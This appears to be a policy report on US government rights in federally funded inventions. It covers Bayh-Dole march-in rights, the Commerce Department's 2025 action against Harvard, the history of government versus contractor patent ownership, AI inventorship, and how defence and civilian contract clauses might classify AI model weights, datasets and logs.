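The agency that funded an invention may march in if it determines that at least one of four statutory grounds applies:

1. The owner has not taken effective steps to achieve "practical application" of the invention, and is not expected to do so within a reasonable time.
2. There is a health or safety need that the owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting.
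3. Federal regulations require public use of the invention, and the owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting the requirement.
4. An exclusive licensee has broken its agreement to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained the agreement or a waiver.

Under its march-in rights, the agency can require the owner or exclusive licensee to license a "responsible applicant" on terms that are reasonable in the circumstances. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. The owner keeps the patent under this compulsory licence and may still receive royalties.

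Anyone may ask an agency to march in, and an agency can also start the process on its own initiative. The agency first notifies the contractor and may consult informally. If it decides to go ahead, it must give written notice of its reasons. If facts are disputed, it may hold a closed hearing with evidence and testimony. A contractor, inventor, patent owner or exclusive licensee who loses has 60 days to appeal to the US Court of Federal Claims.

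If an agency orders a licence because of a failure to achieve practical application or to meet public-use requirements, the order has no effect until the appeals are over. Orders based on health, safety or domestic manufacturing can take effect sooner, so in an emergency an agency would have a strong reason to rely on health or safety.

### Forty-six years without a march-in

Agencies have received about a dozen march-in petitions since 1980 and turned down all of them, according to GAO. Most sought lower prices for drugs or other medical technologies. No court has reviewed a march-in decision, so the meaning of the four grounds is unsettled.

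The best-known petitions concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance. The University of California had developed it with grants from the health and defence departments. Between 2016 and 2021, petitioners asked both departments to march in, arguing that the US price was not reasonable, but both refused. In its last refusal, in March 2023, the health department said the drug was already widely available and march-in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given the length of the proceedings and the little time left on the patents. The three patents in the petitions expire between May 2026 and August 2027.

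The second reason could apply to many successful products. By the time a high price becomes a public issue, much of the patent term may have passed, and a contested march-in would take up more of it. But the power may have some effect even if no agency uses it. Several people told GAO that the threat of march-in gives agencies leverage over owners who are slow to bring an invention to market.

### Should a high price be enough?

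The Act does not mention price as a ground for march-in. Supporters of price-based march-in rely on the Act's definition of practical application, which requires the invention's benefits to be "available to the public on reasonable terms". They argue that a drug patients cannot afford does not meet that standard. Opponents say the Act's text, history and purpose show that Congress never intended it to control prices, and that putting the product on the market is enough. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which received many of the petitions, has consistently sided with opponents.

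Successive administrations have disagreed about whether price can justify march-in. In January 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed to rule out march-in based on price alone. It received more than 81,000 comments and left the provision out of its final rule in 2023. In December 2023 it published draft guidance under which agencies could consider price alongside other factors, on either the practical application or the health and safety ground. The guidance would not bind agencies even if NIST finalised it.

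The draft is cautious about price, the issue that attracted most attention, and does not define an unreasonable price. Only two of its eight hypothetical cases discuss price, and these involve water purification and respiratory masks in a public health emergency. None of the three cases about drug development discusses it. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that has filed march-in petitions, criticised the draft for not comparing US prices with those in other countries.

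GAO analysed 51,762 comments on the draft and found that 91% supported it. That figure is weak evidence of public opinion, because 98% of the comments followed one of nine templates, and one supportive template accounted for more than 42,000. About 64% of the 1,022 comments that did not follow a template supported the draft. All 52 comments from universities opposed it. As of December 2025, NIST had no date for finishing the draft, and officials said that agencies and other interested parties had not reached enough agreement.

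The universities mainly worried that companies would stop licensing their inventions. A company that licenses an early-stage invention may spend far more on development than the government spent on the original research. If an agency could later license a competitor because it thought the price was too high, investors might choose a technology developed without federal money. Opponents expect the effect to spread well beyond medicine, to fields such as semiconductors and computing. Supporters answer that taxpayers took the early risk and should not have to pay a monopoly price for the result.

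The likely benefit of march-in appears modest. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and Bhaven Sampat, whose study GAO summarises, found that of 883 new drugs approved from 1985 to 2022, only 18 had patents that all disclosed federal support. A competitor to any other drug might still need licences to patents that march-in does not cover. The possible harm is harder to estimate because it depends on how investors would react to the use of march-in, which has never happened. The small number of eligible drugs weakens the case for march-in as a general answer to drug prices, but it also means that a few carefully chosen cases are less likely to deter investors from federally funded research in general.

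### The action against Harvard

On 8 August 2025 the Commerce Department threatened to use its powers against Harvard University on a much larger scale than any petitioner had suggested. In a letter to Harvard's president, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered an "immediate comprehensive review" of the university's federally funded research and said the department was starting the march-in process. Harvard held more than 5,800 patents in July 2024, according to The Nation Thailand's *Trump administration moves to seize or license Harvard patents*, but the Act would reach only those that came from federally funded work.

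The letter covered two separate powers, as the law firm MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* explains. One was march-in, the section 203 power over licences to third parties. The other was the section 202 power to take title if Harvard had not disclosed inventions or elected title on time. According to another law firm, WSGR, the department also questioned whether Harvard had met the manufacturing preference and achieved practical application. The department gave Harvard until 5 September to list its federally funded patents and prove that it had complied.

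The department asked for much of the information universities already report through iEdison, and Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* raised the possibility that the action was more political than substantive. Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that there was "no articulation of any legal theory". Even Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, which wants agencies to use march-in rights to lower drug prices, objected that the letter did not identify a specific product that was overpriced or in short supply. That omission is a serious weakness because the statute requires a finding about a particular invention, not a university's general conduct.

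Harvard has disputed the allegations. Six months after the letter, GAO reported that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. The university and the administration were in a federal appeals court in October 2026, but Moody (2026), in *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings*, says those cases are about research funding and international students. It is unclear whether the patent review is still open.

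Lutnick also said in September 2025 that taxpayers should receive half the profit from federally funded university patents. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that NIST then issued a funding notice under which recipients might have to pay royalties or share revenue with the Commerce Department. For a company negotiating a new agreement, such a term could matter more than march-in, because the government could collect the money without proving any of the four march-in grounds.

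### What march-in cannot reach

March-in applies only to patented inventions. Suppose an AI lab patents a cheaper training method, and the agency that paid for the work later forces the lab to license the patent to a competitor. The competitor can use the method without infringing the patent, but it does not get the lab's training code, model weights or data, or any help from the lab's engineers. A patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, but it need not include everything that makes a commercial system work well.

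A licence might not give the competitor all the rights it needs to use the method. Other patents may cover the same system, and march-in does not apply to those the lab obtained with its own money. Drugs have the same problem. A health department study found that, of 63 drug products with at least one unexpired patent disclosing federal support, 50 also had other patents.

Patents are also a poor guide to which technology is most valuable. GAO counted US patents that disclosed federal support and had application dates from 2000 to 2024, and about one in ten involved computer technology. But one researcher cited by GAO estimates that only half the firms that do research and development patent their innovations. Some firms avoid patenting their most important innovations because patents expire. A frontier lab that relies on secrecy would have the same reason not to patent.

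The lab cannot decide on its own to keep a subject invention secret. It has to disclose to the agency anything that "is or may be patentable". If it elects title, it has to apply for a patent, which normally leads to publication. If it does not, the agency can take title and apply itself.

In practice, the lab has more discretion than these rules suggest, because it first decides which of its many small improvements are inventions. Patent law does not give it a clear test. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that merely applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent. In *Ex parte Desjardins* the same year, a US Patent and Trademark Office panel took a more favourable view of a Google DeepMind application for a way of training a model on new tasks without losing what it had learned from earlier ones. A public project may therefore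 produce some patentable training methods, but march-in would still not give anyone a copy of the model.

### When AI helps to make the invention

Only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit upheld the rejection of two applications that named an AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that this means a natural person.

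A person who uses AI can still be an inventor. In guidance issued in November 2025, the Patent Office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or ordinary software. The office considers whether a person *conceived* the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Under the 2024 guidance that this replaced, the office borrowed a test for joint human inventors and considered whether the person's contribution was significant enough. It now uses that test only when more than one person may have contributed.

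If an engineer works out a new training method and asks an AI agent to write the code and run the experiments, the engineer is the inventor, because an inventor may leave the testing to colleagues or machines. Whether the method is a subject invention then depends on the ordinary test.

The case is harder if the engineer only asks for a cheaper way to train a model and the AI system devises the method. Neither setting a goal nor recognising a good answer counts as conception. If no person conceived the method, it has no inventor in law, and nobody can obtain a valid patent. The lab would also have no inventor from whom to take title, as *Stanford v. Roche* requires.

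The method would then probably not be a subject invention, because the Bayh-Dole Act covers only inventions that are or may be patentable or otherwise protectable under patent law. The lab would have no duty under the Act to disclose it, and the government would get neither a patent licence nor march-in rights. An agency could argue that the lab should disclose such results anyway, so that someone can check whether a person contributed enough to be the inventor. This argument is untested and depends on records of what the engineer and the AI system each did.

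The lab could keep such a method as a trade secret, even though public money paid for all the work. An agency that wants to use the method should therefore not rely on the patent clause. It could require the lab to deliver a written description of every significant method developed in the project, whether a person or an AI system devised it, and then use its data rights in that description.

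## Has contractor ownership worked better than government ownership?

The Bayh-Dole Act settled in law a dispute that began during the Second World War. The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed research contracts with universities and companies on an unprecedented scale, and it needed a rule for who would own the resulting patents.

OSRD's first contracts gave the government title to inventions. *The Government Patent Register*, by Gross and Sampat, reports that some firms were reluctant to work on those terms, so in 1941 the office adopted what became known as the "long form". It let contractors keep title to their inventions and gave the government a royalty-free licence, which Picker (2014) describes as covering "military, naval, and national defense purposes". The "short form" let the government decide whether to patent an invention and who would control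 the rights. OSRD used it for academic researchers, for much of its medical research, and where public money was creating a capability that industry did not yet have.

The long form appeared in about 67% of the contracts whose patent terms survive, but long-form contracts accounted for only 34% of the money. Because OSRD used both rules at once and chose between them according to the type of work, the success of wartime research is poor evidence for either rule.

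### Why the Manhattan Project took title

A presidential directive ordered that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, be controlled through patents. The Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge, then used the short form in all its new contracts and began renegotiating the long-form contracts already in force.

Officials worried that scientists who owned patents might try to control how others used their inventions, or that an inventor abroad might patent something first. The physicist Leo Szilard had already asked for payment for a patent on nuclear chain reactions, which he had filed before the American project began. In a report carried by the radio station WVIA (2008), the historian Alex Wellerstein called the policy an attempt to get "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry". In *Patenting the bomb* (2008), he writes that the bomb was then new and almost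 unregulated, and that the project's administrators took patents seriously as a way to control it after the war, although patents now look inadequate for that purpose.

Even so, the short form did not cover everything the project used. Glenn Seaborg's team had done most of its fundamental plutonium work before it had an OSRD contract, so that work would now be called the team's background IP. The government therefore did not automatically own the patents on processes it used to make plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, as Wellerstein explains in *Atomic Patents*.

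The Manhattan Project is a useful precedent for a government that wants to control a dangerous technology. It is much weaker evidence about which ownership rule leads to more inventions or wider use of them, because officials did not choose the short form for either purpose.

### The case for each side

After the war, several agencies took over parts of OSRD's work, each with its own patent policy. The Atomic Energy Commission and the agriculture, health and interior departments took title to contractors' inventions. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) generally took only a licence, leaving title with the contractor. Defense supplied about half of the $12 billion spent on research and development nationwide in 1961, according to the U.S. Senate's *Preliminary Report re Patent Practices of the Dept of Defense* (1961). Contractor ownership was therefore already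 common in industry two decades before Bayh-Dole.

Patents are usually justified on the grounds that firms will not risk money on inventing if competitors can copy the result. The case for government title is that this reason is much weaker when taxpayers have already paid for the invention and taken the risk. A private patent may then make the public pay twice, first through taxes and again through higher prices. *Public Research and Private Development* (Eisenberg, 1996) traces the fullest early version of this position to a 1947 report by the US Attorney General, who also feared that the government would end up favouring particular firms. He wanted the government to own the patents, let anyone use them without royalties, and pay for development itself if no company would develop an invention on those terms.

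Supporters of government title also denied that it would make firms refuse the work. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear programme, had dealt with contractors under both policies, because the navy let them keep their patents and the Atomic Energy Commission did not. The introduction to the U.S. Senate's *Patent Policies of Government Departments and Agencies, 1960* credits him with refuting the argument that government title would drive contractors away or raise prices. That judgment came from his own side, since Senator Russell Long, who had invited him to speak, was an ally in the dispute.

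The strongest argument for contractor ownership is that a company may be unwilling to pay to turn an invention into a product if rivals can copy the result. The contractor also usually employs the inventors and has the unpatented know-how, and the government cannot provide either to another company when it licenses the invention.

Eisenberg finds these arguments powerful for commercial contractors of any size but less so for universities, because a university, like the government, has to find someone else to make the product. For political reasons, Congress nonetheless gave universities and small firms a right to title in 1980 and left out large firms.

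#### From Kennedy to Bayh-Dole

President Kennedy sought a compromise in a 1963 memorandum. The government would normally take title if the contract aimed to create products for the general public, directly concerned public health or welfare, or paid the contractor to run a government facility. It would also normally take title in fields that public money had largely created, where a patent might give one company a dominant position. A contractor would normally keep title if it already had technical competence and commercial business in the field and the government wanted it to build on existing technology for official use. Agencies could make exceptions and continued to follow different policies.

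Under Kennedy's test, a frontier AI lab that adapted its own model for an agency would probably have kept title to any resulting patents. The government would have had a good claim to the patents if it had paid for an entirely new line of AI research in its own computing centre.

President Nixon made it easier for contractors to obtain exclusive rights in 1971, but the pressure that led to Bayh-Dole came mainly from universities. After Defense rules changed in 1975, many of them had to apply for title one invention at a time, and the number of such requests rose by 80% the next year. Officials at the health department then began taking longer to decide similar requests and reconsidering the agreements that gave universities title in advance.

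Large defence contractors had less to complain about, because they could often keep their patents already. President Carter proposed giving large firms exclusive licences only in the fields they agreed to develop. The Senate voted 60 to 34 against an amendment to the Bayh-Dole bill that would have given large firms title to their inventions. President Reagan's 1983 memorandum gave them much of what the Senate had refused in 1980.

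### The 28,000 government patents

Supporters of Bayh-Dole still rely heavily on a statistic from the 1970s. Fossum (2026) repeats it in *I helped invent the smartphone camera*, writing that by 1980 the government owned roughly 28,000 patents and companies had licensed fewer than 5% of them. The Council for Innovation Promotion, an advocacy group for stronger patent rights, cited the same percentage in a letter to the White House (C4IP, 2025) and concluded that most federally funded inventions had gone unused.

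According to a federal count, the government held 28,021 unexpired patents at the end of the 1976 fiscal year. A chart from the period, *Government Owned Patents*, gave the licensed share as below 5%, compared with an estimated 33% for university patents.

Eisenberg shows that the problem with this comparison is how the government came to own these patents. About 63% of them came from the Department of Defense, which generally let contractors keep title if they wanted it. The government was therefore left mainly with inventions whose developers had declined title, and other companies had licensed only 282 of the Defense patents. The health department, which was less willing to give up title, had licensed 75 of its 325 patents, or 23%. That is still below the 33% estimated for universities, but much closer to it than 5% is.

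Licences are also a poor measure of use. The government rarely stopped anyone from using its patents, and people in the field knew they did not need a formal licence. Some of the inventions recorded as unused were probably in use.

A 1968 study by the consulting firm Harbridge House found that companies had used only 12.4% of a sample of government-sponsored inventions patented in 1957 and 1962. Contractors with experience in the field had used 23.8% of the inventions they owned and 13.3% of those they did not own.

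This evidence for contractor ownership has the same selection problem. Defense had funded 83% of the sample, so the contractors could usually have kept title, and they presumably did so for the inventions that looked most valuable. The consultants concluded that neither rule was best in every case. They thought exclusive rights helped most when an invention needed a lot of private development and had a small market, or when the firms in the industry cared a great deal about patents.

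### What happened after ownership changed

Fossum credits university technology transfer since Bayh-Dole with more than 21,000 start-ups, over 200 drugs and vaccines, and nearly $2 trillion for the US economy. His own invention illustrates the case for exclusive rights. He led the development of a camera sensor at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and an exclusive licence from the California Institute of Technology, which owned the patents, helped his company attract investors. But neither his story nor the totals show how many of these products would have reached the market under government ownership.

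Studies that compare universities before and after 1980 attribute less of the growth in patenting to the Bayh-Dole Act. *The Growth of Patenting and Licensing by U.S. Universities* (Mowery, Nelson, Sampat and colleagues, 2001) compared Stanford and the University of California, which had active patent programmes before the Act, with Columbia, which became active only afterwards. Ten years after the Act, the three had similar patent portfolios. The paper concluded that the Act was one of several causes of the growth in patenting, alongside the rise of biomedical research. Mowery and Sampat (2005) found that universities' share of US patents rose from less than 0.3% in 1963 to nearly 4% in 1999, but that the growth began to accelerate before 1980.

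Sampat (2003) found little evidence that the increase in university patenting and licensing had led to more technology transfer. He also found no systematic evidence that it had damaged public science, so his results do not support the Act's harshest critics either.

The clearest evidence that ownership affects behaviour comes from Norway. Norwegian professors owned their inventions outright until 2003, when a reform gave ownership to the universities and left professors with about a third of the income. *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* (Hvide and Jones, 2018) uses national records to compare university researchers with other Norwegians, including people with doctorates who worked elsewhere. After the reform, university researchers' rates of starting companies and filing patents both fell by about half, and measures of quality fell too.

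Norway's reform took rights from individual inventors, not from the government, and it shows that people respond strongly to losing most of the income from their inventions. This does not establish that a company should own what its employees invent at public expense, because those employees have normally already assigned their rights to the company.

There is less evidence on defence contractors. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) compared small businesses that narrowly won US Air Force awards with those that narrowly lost. Awards that let firms propose their own ideas led to more private investment and more military use of the technology. Awards for products the Air Force had specified had no comparable benefit and mainly helped winners get more awards from the same programme. The study shows that who chooses the problem can matter even when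 ownership stays the same, but it did not compare different ownership rules.

Gross and Sampat have assembled records of more than 110,000 government-funded patents that could support a proper comparison, and they point out that nobody has yet used government-wide data to evaluate patent policy. Their figures do not show an obvious benefit from the change in the 1980s. In the mid-1960s, government-funded research produced about half a patent per $10 million spent, adjusted for inflation. By 1990, it produced less than a quarter of a patent for the same amount. However, the later records may be less complete, and many other things changed over that period.

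### Should the government take a share of the income?

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 would mostly leave title unchanged and bring in money for the government. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's plan, for example, would take half of universities' income from federally funded patents. In *Is the government's claim to university patent royalties a better deal*, the lawyers Chan and Tierney (2026) write that a carefully designed version could have benefits, including stronger enforcement of patents. Mondaq's copy of their article stresses that the plan is about "sharing cash flows, not title".

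Woodson (2026) argues in *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* that universities should start thinking about what could replace the Bayh-Dole Act. Other rich countries use repayable grants and loans that come with a shareholding, and Israel and dozens of other countries run public funds that invest like venture capitalists. Woodson also cites Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, whose portfolio exceeds 434 billion Singapore dollars. However, Temasek is a general investor, so its size doesn't show how much a government could earn from research.

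Fossum describes a proposal to give one agency a greater say in licensing the inventions it funds. The agency appears to be the NSF, whose draft rules the Bayh-Dole Coalition commented on in August 2026.

The coalition is an advocacy group whose members include universities, companies and venture investors. In *Impacts of Proposed Patent Royalty Tax* (2025), it says that early drafts of Bayh-Dole contained a similar "payback" provision, which Congress removed after federal agencies warned that it would hinder commercialisation. It adds that most university licensing offices already lose money. In its poll of members, 94% said universities would struggle to maintain current licensing levels under a levy, but the respondents had joined a group to defend the Act.

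Opponents also argue that the government already gets a better return through taxes. *Secretary Lutnick's Royalty Grab* (2026), a commentary on the patent news site IPWatchdog, estimates that the levy would raise at most $1.8 billion a year, while commercial activity based on university patents produces over $6 billion in federal tax. According to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2025), Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes the levy, estimates that university research parks produce twenty times as much tax revenue as the levy would raise.

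These comparisons weaken the case for the levy less than they seem to, because the government could collect both the levy and taxes. Whether it gained revenue overall would depend on how much commercial activity the levy prevented. On IPWatchdog's figures, it would gain unless activity fell by about 23%, assuming that tax and royalties shrank at the same rate. The Norwegian result makes a fall of that size conceivable. However, professors there lost two-thirds of their income from an invention, whereas Lutnick's levy would fall on the universities. A full accounting would also have to include the products that the levy kept from reaching the public.

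Joseph Allen objects to the broader idea of the government as an investor. In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (2026), he calls it "a profoundly bad idea" to manage federal research like a venture fund. Even the Attorney General's 1947 report, the strongest official case for government ownership, rejected royalties on the ground that taxpayers had already paid for the technology.

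A share of income would not solve the access problems in government contracting either. An agency could receive half the royalties on a technology, or own shares in the company that makes it, and still have no right to give the code to another supplier.

### A large firm with one main customer

Findings about universities and drugs apply only partly to a large government contractor. Unlike a university, the contractor can develop its own inventions, so it does not need patents to attract another company to do so. Drug makers also face unusual costs after the initial discovery. CSIS's *Universities, Patents, and the Future of U.S. Competitiveness* notes that development can cost billions of dollars and take more than a decade, and that fewer than 14% of drugs pass clinical trials. Eisenberg, who focused on medical research, warned that her conclusions might differ in another field because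 drug and biotechnology firms depend so heavily on patents.

Title to a patent is worth less to a firm that sells mainly to the government. Because the government has a licence, the firm can use the patent to exclude competitors only from sales to other customers.

The *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026), written by people involved in running the Energy Department programme, reports that a disagreement with companies over the government's rights contributed to a delay of several months in the negotiations. The department narrowed its data licence, excluded commercial use and let firms withhold software. Some companies were still worried because they hoped to sell the technology to the government for non-commercial purposes, which the licence would still cover.

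Secrecy can reduce the value of title further. During the Second World War, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, which delayed the patents and barred the applicants from disclosing their inventions. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that the affected firms moved their patenting into other fields and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. A contractor may therefore avoid a field if it expects the government to restrict what it can sell, even if it would keep title.

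Whether a large firm will accept government ownership probably depends on its other business. In 1962 the National Institutes of Health began to require drug companies to sign a patent agreement before they tested compounds developed with public money. The agreement limited their rights in any new uses they discovered, and companies that contracted with the researchers could also have to license their background patents. Almost all the companies refused to sign and stopped testing the compounds, and the dispute lasted until 1968. The companies had plenty of their own compounds to work on and feared that publicly funded research would contaminate their private research.

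Rickover's nuclear contractors kept working under government title, in a field where the state was the main customer and controlled much of the technology. A frontier AI lab with large commercial sales is more like the drug companies. It can turn down the contract, and would be most likely to if the government's terms applied to the models it sells to other customers.

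## Does the law treat model weights as software, as data or as neither?

The American defence rules set standard licences for technical data and computer software, but neither definition mentions model weights. A lab considering a government contract therefore cannot tell directly from the rules which licence would apply to its models.

A weights file is a long list of numbers, arranged in tables, with labels showing where in the model each table belongs. A model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up about 140 gigabytes. A separate program, called the inference code, produces an answer by converting the user's words into numbers, combining them with the weights (mostly by multiplying and adding) and converting the result back into words. The weights do nothing without that program, but it is often short and freely available, and it will run any weights of the right shape,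 good or bad. Most of the lab's spending went into producing the weights.

### The case for software

The current Department of War clause defines a computer program as instructions, rules or routines "capable of causing a computer to perform a specific operation". A lab could call its weights rules, since they determine how the model answers a question. But the instructions to multiply are in the inference code, and they stay the same whatever numbers are in the weights file. Source code also needs another program to translate or run it, but that program follows the instructions in the source code, and it is hard to identify any instructions in the weights.

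"Computer software" covers programs and also "related material" that would let someone recreate the software. Model weights are clearly such material if "the software" means the working model, because nobody could recreate the model without them. They are not if it means only the inference code, because an engineer could rebuild that code and load a different model.

The test for when software has been "developed" favours the wider reading because it has a separate rule for software that is not a program. Such software must have been tested or analysed enough to show that it can reasonably be expected to perform its purpose. Labs test models in much this way before releasing them. DFARS's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), the version found in older contracts, has the same rule.

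The civilian definition gives slightly more support to the argument that weights are software. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data-General* (2014), a program may consist of statements that "allow or cause" a computer to perform an operation. Weights allow a computer to answer questions, but to qualify as a program they would still have to count as instructions, rules, routines or statements.

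### The case for data

Under the defence clause, a computer database is any collection of data that a computer can process. Taken literally, this definition fits a weights file better than any other. The objection is that people normally use a database to look up its contents, and nobody can look up a fact in a weight. The text cannot settle the matter, because its definitions of software and databases each exclude the other.

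The defence department gets a standard licence to a database only if the database qualifies as technical data, which means recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature". Weights probably meet that test if they count as information, since they resemble the settings of a complicated machine.

A lab has good reason to resist having its model weights classified as technical data. If the lab trained the model entirely with its own money, classifying the weights as software would give the government restricted rights, which would let it run the model on only one computer at a time. Classifying them as technical data would give it limited rights, which would let officials run and modify the model throughout the government, provided they did not release it outside the government or use it for manufacture. It is unclear whether using one model to train another would count as manufacture.

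The greater danger for the lab is the exception to limited rights for data needed to operate or maintain a product, or to train people on it. A model cannot run without its weights, so officials could claim unlimited rights in a privately funded model once the lab delivered it. The lab's best reply is that the exception covers information about how to run a product, such as the drawings in *FlightSafety*, not the product itself. The exception excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data", but weights do not obviously describe how a manufacturer makes something or performs a process, as that term requires.

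### The case for neither

Some lawyers doubt that weights fit either category. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), written by the law firm Bradley, says the categories are hard to apply to weights and sometimes don't apply at all. SOF AT&L's *Intellectual Property from the Government Perspective* (2026), a presentation by government acquisition lawyers for US special operations forces, lists AI among the technologies for which the nature of the IP is still an open question.

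The defence department would be worst off if weights were neither technical data nor software. The contractor keeps every right that the clause does not grant, so the department could pay for an entire training run and get no standard licence to the result. It also could not use the deferred ordering clause to demand the file later, because that clause covers only technical data and software. The department would presumably argue that a contract to supply a model implies permission to run it, but that permission might not extend to giving the weights to another supplier.

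An agency can reduce the risk by naming the weights in its order and writing a licence for them. Before the overhaul, the DFARS directed planners to consider "related recorded information" as well as software when working out what they would need to build, test and support a system. Weights fit that phrase however a court might classify them.

Civilian contracts largely avoid the problem. The Federal Acquisition Regulation clause defines data as recorded information in any form, except information incidental to contract administration. Newly trained weights would therefore count as data first produced under the contract, and the agency would have unlimited rights in them, whichever of the three classifications applied.

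| Classification of the weights | If the lab paid for all the training | If both sides paid | If the government paid for all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract: noncommercial software | Restricted rights | Government purpose rights | Unlimited rights |
| Defence contract: technical data | Limited rights, or unlimited rights if the operation exception applies | Government purpose rights, with the same exception | Unlimited rights |
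| Defence contract: neither | No standard licence | No standard licence | No standard licence |
| Civilian contract: any of these | The lab may withhold secret weights it trained earlier, unless the agency has added wording to demand them | Unlimited rights in weights first produced under the contract | Unlimited rights in weights first produced under the contract |

When a lab delivers a working model, the best reading of the defence rules is probably that the model is software. The buyer wants the model to perform a task, and the lab tests whether it does. Treating the model as technical data could also give the government unlimited rights in a model it did not pay to develop, which is hard to reconcile with a system that bases rights on funding.

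The lawyers Evans and Conroy (2024), in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, also treat weights as software. They describe parameters updated through machine learning as changes to code, but give no argument for this. They wrote before the overhaul, but the 2026 defence clause still separates software from databases and still supports their observation that the department can have unlimited rights in software it has never received.

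If the lab already sells the model to the public, the software label has another advantage, because both defence and civilian buyers then start from the seller's own licence. Civilian agencies can no longer rely on the standard commercial software licence clause, which GSA, the government's central buying agency, lists among those the overhaul removed.

### Training code, datasets, test results and logs

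Training code is software under both sets of rules. The defence definition includes design details, so a written recipe for a training run may be software even if it contains no code. If the lab puts the recipe in a user manual it must deliver, the government gets unlimited rights in the manual.

According to Evans and Conroy, training datasets are databases and can be as valuable to a buyer as code. An agency with a good dataset can train a competing model without seeing the original developer's source code. Under defence contracts, however, a dataset may be neither software nor technical data. Evans and Conroy give the example of a record of benefit claims and how officials resolved them. Their view fits the current definition of technical data, which requires scientific or technical information and excludes financial, administrative and management information. Flight recordings or records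 of cyberattacks would more easily qualify as technical data. A dataset scraped from the web might contain both chemistry papers and romance novels, and the definition has no rule for classifying the mixture.

The benefit claims would count as data under the civilian clause, so the agency would get unlimited rights in them if the contractor compiled them during the contract. Evans and Conroy write that a civilian agency can also obtain the right to use a database internally when the contractor only used it to perform the work. The agency needs wording beyond the basic clause for this, because the basic clause lets the contractor withhold confidential data it developed privately.

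Commercial sale protects a dataset less than it protects software. Evans and Conroy think that civilian agencies' default rights in databases would probably override a commercial licence. They also warn that the defence department reads its exception for operation and training data very broadly and might try to apply it to datasets. A contractor can also give the department a dataset unintentionally, for example through a broad right to audit the system's quality.

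If a defence contract calls for tests of the model, the government has unlimited rights in the resulting technical data, even if the lab paid to develop the model. Officials could publish the model's failures or show them to a competitor. The lab could keep tighter control of the test questions and the scoring program if it wrote them earlier at its own expense.

How the law classifies usage logs depends on what people asked. An engineer's questions about a turbine are probably technical data, while an official's draft budget is probably administrative or financial information, which falls outside the standard defence licence. In civilian contracts, the government would normally have unlimited rights in logs first produced in performing the work.

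The contractor may also use data it first produces under a civilian contract, unless the law or the contract forbids it. Evans and Conroy wrote in 2024 that agencies were increasingly restricting the use of contract data to train AI. The restrictions have since tightened. According to the National Law Review, White House memoranda of April 2025 require covered agencies to stop vendors from using non-public government data to train models for any purpose outside the contract. The rule applies to contracts awarded or renewed after 1 October 2025. A lab may therefore have a full set of logs that it isn't permitted to train on.

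### What private right protects the weights?

Data-rights clauses divide a lab's rights but do not create them, so the lab still needs some right in its weights to begin with.

Copyright in model weights is doubtful in the United States because it requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose applicant had named a machine as the sole author. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office said that a person can own copyright in AI-assisted work if they determined enough of its expression, but concluded that writing prompts is not enough with current technology. The court and the office considered the output of AI systems, so neither decided whether anyone is the author of the weights.

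Their reasoning still weakens a lab's claim to copyright in its weights. Engineers choose the data, the design and the goal of training, and an algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors. No person chooses the numbers. Most of the engineers' choices are methods, which copyright does not protect. The expense of training does not support the claim either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone does not earn copyright.

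Copyright protects the machine-readable code that a compiler produces automatically from a programmer's text. A lab might compare its weights to this code, but a compiler translates something a person wrote, and training does not. A more promising argument is that the lab selected its training data creatively, but the lab would have to show that this selection is still recognisable in the weights.

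Other countries may reach different answers. British law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements needed to create them, although the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. The European Union has a separate right for databases that required substantial investment. But its Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) that investment in creating the data does not count, which is a serious obstacle to claiming the right for weights that a lab creates by training.

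Patents can protect some methods of training or running a model, but not the weights themselves. Someone who steals the weights does not repeat the training, so a patent on the training method may not help. US law lets the owner of a patented process act against imported products made with it, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit held that this rule covers physical goods and not information. A licence to use the weights may not be enough for the government, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation clause implies no patent licence.

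#### Secrecy and its limits

Trade secrecy suits weights much better than copyright does, at least while the lab keeps them on its own servers and sells only access. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not require a human author, but the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The Act also allows competitors to develop a similar model independently or reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully.

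Delivering weights to the government is therefore risky, because a lab could lose its main protection for a model through a clerical error. The civilian clause, like the defence one, treats unmarked data as delivered with unlimited rights. The contractor cannot add a marking later if somebody has already disclosed the data outside the government without restriction.

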